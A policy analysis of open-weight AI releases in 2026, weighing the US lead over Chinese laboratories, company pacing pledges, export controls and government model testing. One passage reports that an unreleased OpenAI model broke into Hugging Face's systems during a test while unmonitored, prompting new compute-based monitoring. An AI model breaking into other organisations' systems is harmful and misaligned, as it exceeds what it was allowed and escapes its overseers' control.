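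Anthropic had ended the strictest part of the restriction itself by then. It released Fable 5 to the public 148 days before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, so competition from an equal open model can't explain the decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a more plausible source of pressure, because it came out while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Or Anthropic may simply have decided that its safeguards were good enough. After launching Fable 5, it could still refuse requests and close accounts, which it could not have done with open weights.

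The delay was long enough to be useful. If selected defenders need five months on average to put a new system to work, as in Commey's baseline, a partner with access from 7 April had a 34% chance of being ready before Fable 5 came out and a 75% chance before K3.1 Pro did. If an American company had published an equally capable model after 30 days, the partner would have had only an 18% chance of being ready before that release. The five-month average is illustrative, but the comparison shows how much a near-frontier release could have reduced defenders' chances of being ready in time.

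### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's conduct that summer is harder to reconcile with the claim that open releases prevent restraint. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

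OpenAI tightened its safeguards after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI introduced new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. It restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed four days later, in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI did not cite a rival's release as a reason to lower its safeguards in either announcement.

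These precautions were still useful after Kimi K3 came out. K3 had never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit in government tests, whereas Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack. If someone had published a model as good as Astra, OpenAI would have had less reason to restrict Astra's users, but it would still have needed to stop its own models from breaking into other companies.

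OpenAI may have had other motives for the pause. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several that cynics might suspect, such as cutting costs before a stock market listing, running short of computing power, or making it harder for newcomers to compete. Whatever the reason, the pause shows that a leading company could accept a few weeks of delay while strong open models were available.

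Strong evidence that an open release led a company to loosen its safeguards would be a company that dropped a safeguard after an open model reached the same level of capability, and gave that model as its reason. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to spot such a case if the company follows its own rules. The existing evidence is weaker. OpenAI wrote the clause three months after DeepSeek published R1, which might suggest a link, but the clause applies equally to closed systems. Anthropic's executive spoke of competitors in general. Open releases seem to have influenced OpenAI mainly by leading it to publish an open model of its own, first through DeepSeek's success and then through the comparison in the gpt-oss tests.

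That record covers a period when open models were usually months behind, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do if open models caught up completely.

### Proposals to slow down together

Companies that will not promise to stop alone might agree to rules that bind them all. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and wrote that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

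In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested that a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

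A wait of 60 to 90 days is close to the shortest estimates of the open-weight lag, such as 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. Most estimates of China's lag are three to eight months. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese progress did not slow, a seven-month lead would run out during the third 75-day wait.

The real delay would probably be shorter than the wait, because a company could keep doing research with its older models. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. The work done in a wait of w days would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the delay is w(1 − 1/s). For a wait of 75 days, that is 25 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast and 50 days if it makes it three times as fast. A seven-month lead would then cover about eight waits in the first case and four in the second. So the rule would delay a company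 most when AI was accelerating research most, which is also when Amodei thinks caution matters most.

An open release could defeat the purpose of such a wait. If an American company published an equally strong model 30 days after a competitor finished its own, and a Chinese laboratory took another 30 days to get it running, the laboratory could use it for research from day 60, while the competitor would have to wait until day 75 to do the same with its own. This was unlikely given the actual lags in late 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, long after any such wait would have ended.

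### What pacing would mean for China and open models

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, and Anthropic wants to protect that lead. In its July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic called again for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. If these measures worked, they would make the American slowdown safer, but they would not make Chinese companies slow down. In its policy, Anthropic says third parties should ideally govern every relevant frontier developer, and countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

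Amodei told critics in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But he considers open models riskier than closed ones. The Decoder reports that he is especially worried about biology, where a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences would take years to build.

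Critics who want faster progress think pacing would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He says the plan requires inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model, which an open-weight developer can't provide. He adds that China already leads in open models and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

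Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, so it would benefit from a rule that kept its rivals behind it. This is a good reason for outsiders to write and enforce the rules, and Amodei's November proposals partly do this by relying on legislation and outside evaluators. Mowshowitz instead objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

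Leavy is right that nobody can withdraw published weights, so a law requiring that every model be withdrawable would end American open releases. A narrower law could apply only to models near the frontier. Based on the December figures, it might exempt models like Ergo, and American companies could keep competing with Qwen and Kimi for developers. It would still prevent American companies from publishing models close to the best in the world, the releases most likely to shorten the American lead.

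## Federal policy from the 2025 encouragement of open models onward

The American government has encouraged open-weight models since July 2025 and lets each developer decide whether to publish. Its most forceful known intervention came in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two closed models, and Anthropic shut both down for almost three weeks. Officials have written about the influence that American open models could bring and the danger of Chinese ones, but much less about how an American release could shorten the American lead.

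### Monitoring and export controls before July 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The following July the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), advised against restricting open weights for systems then available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and recommended that the government keep the option of restricting some kinds of weights later.

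That option does not work once a model has been released. Monitoring prevents harm from a dangerous open model only if officials see the danger before its release, either by testing the model or by following the trend in earlier models.

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse a licence, although companies from 18 close partners, such as Japan and Britain, faced looser requirements. Customers abroad could still use the models through apps and programming interfaces.

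The bureau's reasoning resembled the argument for using a lead to be careful. It wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that people could understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights "diffuse globally". It also considered even one leak extremely dangerous, because whoever got the weights could copy them anywhere.

But the rule exempted open weights. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download.

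Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some scale, and two closed models above the compute threshold score 45 and 60. The weaker closed model is exempt, and the stronger one needs a licence. If an American company then releases an open model that scores 65, both closed models are exempt, and the rule controls no weights until someone builds a closed model that scores above 65. One company's release could therefore have lifted the restriction on all the others. The bureau had accepted, at least for exports, that restraint by closed developers achieves little once an equally good open model exists.

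The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, so nobody found out how it would have worked.

### The AI Action Plan

The US federal government published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. A short section, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", begins with domestic benefits. Start-ups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to another company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments.

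The section then turns to other countries. The administration wants America to have "leading open models founded on American values". It argues that such models could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research, and that this gives them "geostrategic value". The decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", but the government should create a supportive environment. The plan recommends five actions:

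1. Develop a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that start-ups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies.
2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).
3. Lay the foundations for running NAIRR on a lasting basis.
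4. Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
5. Have NTIA bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

These actions mostly help people who want to study or use open models. None of them pays a company to train a leading open model or calls for testing a model before its weights are released.

The government has carried out some of this. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI builds open models for science. The foundation also invited bids to run an operations centre for NAIRR. The strategic plan may have taken longer. In August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) still owed an AI plan.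 The list names 15 technologies that the White House considers critical to national security, and open-weight AI is not among them. The omission doesn't cut any funding, but it is odd because the same administration had credited open-weight AI with geostrategic value.

Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) calls the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The plan's section on open models doesn't address that worry.

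### Gaining influence without losing the lead

American open models can increase the country's influence without reducing its technical lead if they are good enough to attract developers but no better than what Chinese laboratories already have. When the White House released its plan, start-ups that wanted a cheap open model mostly used Alibaba's Qwen, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. To win those developers back, an American company has to match the best Chinese open model, which may be months behind the closed frontier.

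Under the formula for the lead, min(*D*, *r* + *a*), a release leaves the lead in usable capability unchanged as long as *r* + *a* is at least *D*. As a rough limit, an American company can therefore publish a model up to *a* months before a Chinese company would reach the same level, because Chinese developers need that long to get the model running.

For Claude Fable 5, D was at most 148 days. If a Chinese laboratory needed 30 days to adopt an American model, an American company could have released an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 from day 118 onward without shortening the lead.

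An American company could have had the best open model for only about a month without reducing the US lead. That is little time to establish a global standard, and a company can't time its release precisely because nobody knows in advance when the next Chinese model will arrive. To stay clearly ahead of Chinese open models, an American company has to give up some of the national lead.

The influence may also be short-lived. Llama came closer than any other American model to being a global standard, but Qwen had overtaken it by September 2025, and shared software probably made the switch easier. The "American values" in a model are even easier to remove. A foreign government could retrain an American model to avoid subjects it censors, just as Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects censored in China.

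The plan's reasoning therefore works best for models some way behind the best closed ones. If American companies have to publish near-frontier models to keep their influence, the United States gives up part of its lead for influence it may have to win again a few months later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026 the administration became more worried about what the strongest models could do in cyberattacks. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary,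 and the order says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some in the industry wanted 14. The difference matters because leads are so short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a closed model, 95 days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which matched it. If OpenAI had delayed its release by 90 days and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the gap would have been five days. With a 30-day delay, it would have been 65. The actual delay could be shorter, since a company can do its own testing while the government does.

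Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export-control directive, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

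The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially stop all their new releases. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, but this account of the reasons is Anthropic's own.

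The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule had deliberately left foreigners free to use closed models through apps, but less than 18 months later officials cut off that kind of access.

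### Why a similar order would fail against open weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have achieved far less. Officials could have told Anthropic and American websites to take the files down, but anyone abroad who had downloaded them in those three days could have kept using them and passed on copies.

How much it matters that open weights can't be recalled depends on when an equally good model would have become available anyway. In this case, Moonshot published one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. If officials had found a serious danger on 12 June, attackers would have had the open model for 145 days before they could download an equal one from China. Taking a closed model offline can prevent most of that exposure.

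The law may also be an obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule did not control weights that a developer had published, an exemption the bureau described as consistent with its general practice. Publishing a model may therefore put it beyond the export controls that officials used against Anthropic.

After an open release, the government's main remaining option is defence. The June order created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. This helps against attackers using any model, but someone still has to install each fix.

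The government's power over closed models gives customers abroad a reason to prefer open ones. A German manufacturer that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. Nobody can switch off a model that runs on the manufacturer's own machines. Each order that cuts off a closed model probably makes open weights more attractive to foreign companies, and the best open weights are Chinese. This is a better argument for American open models than the Action Plan's appeal to American values.

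### The exemption for open models in August

The voluntary testing that followed the June order at first excluded open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. On 4 August officials described the framework to leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Executives thought it risky to skip the tests, even though they were voluntary. OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework.

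*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House did not intend to publish the plan, and that the public knows these details only from people familiar with it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exemption, adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

The exemption is hard to justify. If the framework applies only to models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, it already excludes weaker open models. The exemption then affects only open models that have those abilities, which are the ones most valuable to test before release. It also gives a company with such a model a small incentive to publish the weights, since selling access would bring a government review and publishing would not.

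The White House may have reached the same conclusion. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relays a WIRED report, nine days after the meeting, that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials did this.

### Proposals to keep out Chinese models

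The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived a different dispute over whether American companies should use Chinese open models. Two accounts of an Axios story, ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) and Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), describe what officials had considered.

| Measure | Reported status |
|---|---|
| Put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence | The Commerce Department examined it in 2025 |
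| Restrict Chinese open models under powers over supply-chain security | The department circulated a draft rule in summer 2025, and other officials stopped it |
| Issue official warnings about Chinese laboratories | The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered it in 2025 |
| Let companies use Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for data leaks | The White House considered an executive order |
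| Limit government purchases | Officials were considering it in July 2026 |

The draft rule dates from the same summer as the Action Plan, so the administration was encouraging American open models while parts of it were trying to keep Chinese ones out of the American market. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to win customers. They don't address the main worry of people who want an American lead for the sake of safety, because Chinese laboratories could still download American weights.

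A complete ban would also be very difficult to enforce, as Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Companies can download the weights, rename them and train them further. Cursor, for example, built its Composer models on weights from Moonshot but did most of the training itself. A ban would have to specify how much additional training makes a Chinese model American.

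A ban would force American developers who build on Qwen or Kimi to pay more or settle for weaker models. American companies that publish open models would face less competition at home, and closed providers could charge higher prices, which might pay for more research. Chinese laboratories would lose some customers, but they already earn nothing directly when an American company runs their published weights on its own machines.

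Guancha also relays a claim by a source close to the government that every three to five months, a leading laboratory or one of its allies proposes a ban on open models. Anthropic denies ever asking for one.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter on open weights, which NVIDIA published with 25 signatories. NVIDIA and more than 200 others signed a later version, including Amazon and two of the companies with the strongest closed models, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

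The signatories argue that people will judge American leadership by whether a strong, open ecosystem spreads AI into every sector, rather than by one frontier model. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or leak. If everyone depends on a few closed models, they say, each becomes a single point of failure. The companies ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and address unlawful copying through narrower laws.

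This is a reasonable case for open models in general, but the letter never mentions China. If leadership means widespread use at home, a foreign laboratory that downloads an American model doesn't reduce it. The signatories don't answer the argument for using a lead to be careful, which depends on a different kind of leadership.

Amodei replied for Anthropic a few days later. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He says it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model trained for the Chinese army and security services. He also fears misuse by attackers. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help with that either, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

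Amodei is right about Chinese models, because the Chinese army can use a Chinese laboratory's best model whether or not the laboratory publishes it. But his argument doesn't apply to American models. If an American company publishes a model better than any in China, the Chinese army gains a capability it did not have.

Amodei's position on distillation supports the same conclusion. He wants to stop large-scale distillation, and published weights make it easier, so someone who worries about distillation from a closed frontier model should worry at least as much about open weights of the same quality. This gap in the reply had little practical importance in July 2026, because the best open models were already Chinese. It would matter if an American company released an open model close to the frontier.

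### Testing and safe harbours

Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, instead of a ban. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He says the industry has recently made similar proposals. Mandatory testing would remove the odd incentive in the August framework, since a company would face the same test whether it sold access or published the weights.

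Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be worldwide to work well. An American law that delays the release of Meta's weights can't stop Moonshot from publishing its own in China. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because it would be in danger too.

Even perfect tests of this kind would not protect the American lead, because a model could be useless to terrorists and reliably follow instructions but still save a Chinese laboratory several months. To detect this, testers would also have to compare the model with the best Chinese models. CAISI already makes such comparisons.

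A safe harbour is a legal guarantee that a developer won't face certain penalties or restrictions if it meets stated conditions. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one worked this way, and so would Amodei's exemption for less capable models. A safe harbour could make the rules more predictable for companies that publish weights.

A safe harbour designed to protect the lead might let a company publish any model no better than the best foreign open model. By Raschka's December figures, Ergo would qualify, while an open model as good as Claude Fable 5.2 would need closer review. If Wang was right that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model in September, Meta could not have published it under the safe harbour then.

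This rule would be easy to apply, but a model with an ordinary overall score might be far ahead of Chinese models in one dangerous field. Unless the law also set a fixed limit on biological and cyber abilities, the permitted level would rise with every new Chinese release, as it can under marginal-risk reasoning.

The government could also set conditions without a new regulation. If it funded American open models, as Hedlin proposes, it could require them to pass tests before release. Companies that paid for their own training could ignore those conditions.

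### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, American developers could still decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Testing under the June order was voluntary, and American companies could still use Chinese models.

The Treasury and OSTP had discussed making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report of 18 November carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* names Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies it would cover. DoorDash had signed the July letter. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve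 access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to protect access to open models, partly because they reduce costs.

The federal government seems to have responded to distillation mainly with accusations and recommendations. The June order made it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its specific instructions deals with distillation. In a joint report of 20 November on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction" from American models.

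The report's chairmen compare Chinese open models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison is a little strained, because a company can usually replace a model much more easily than a carrier can replace antennas. The report's concern that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese models is more convincing, since a company may not know it has a reason to switch.

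The committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that the United States has no open alternative with competitive price and performance. Its first recommendation is to build one. An American open model that only matched the Chinese ones would give Chinese laboratories little, but a much better one would let them download the kind of capabilities that the committee wants to stop them from extracting.
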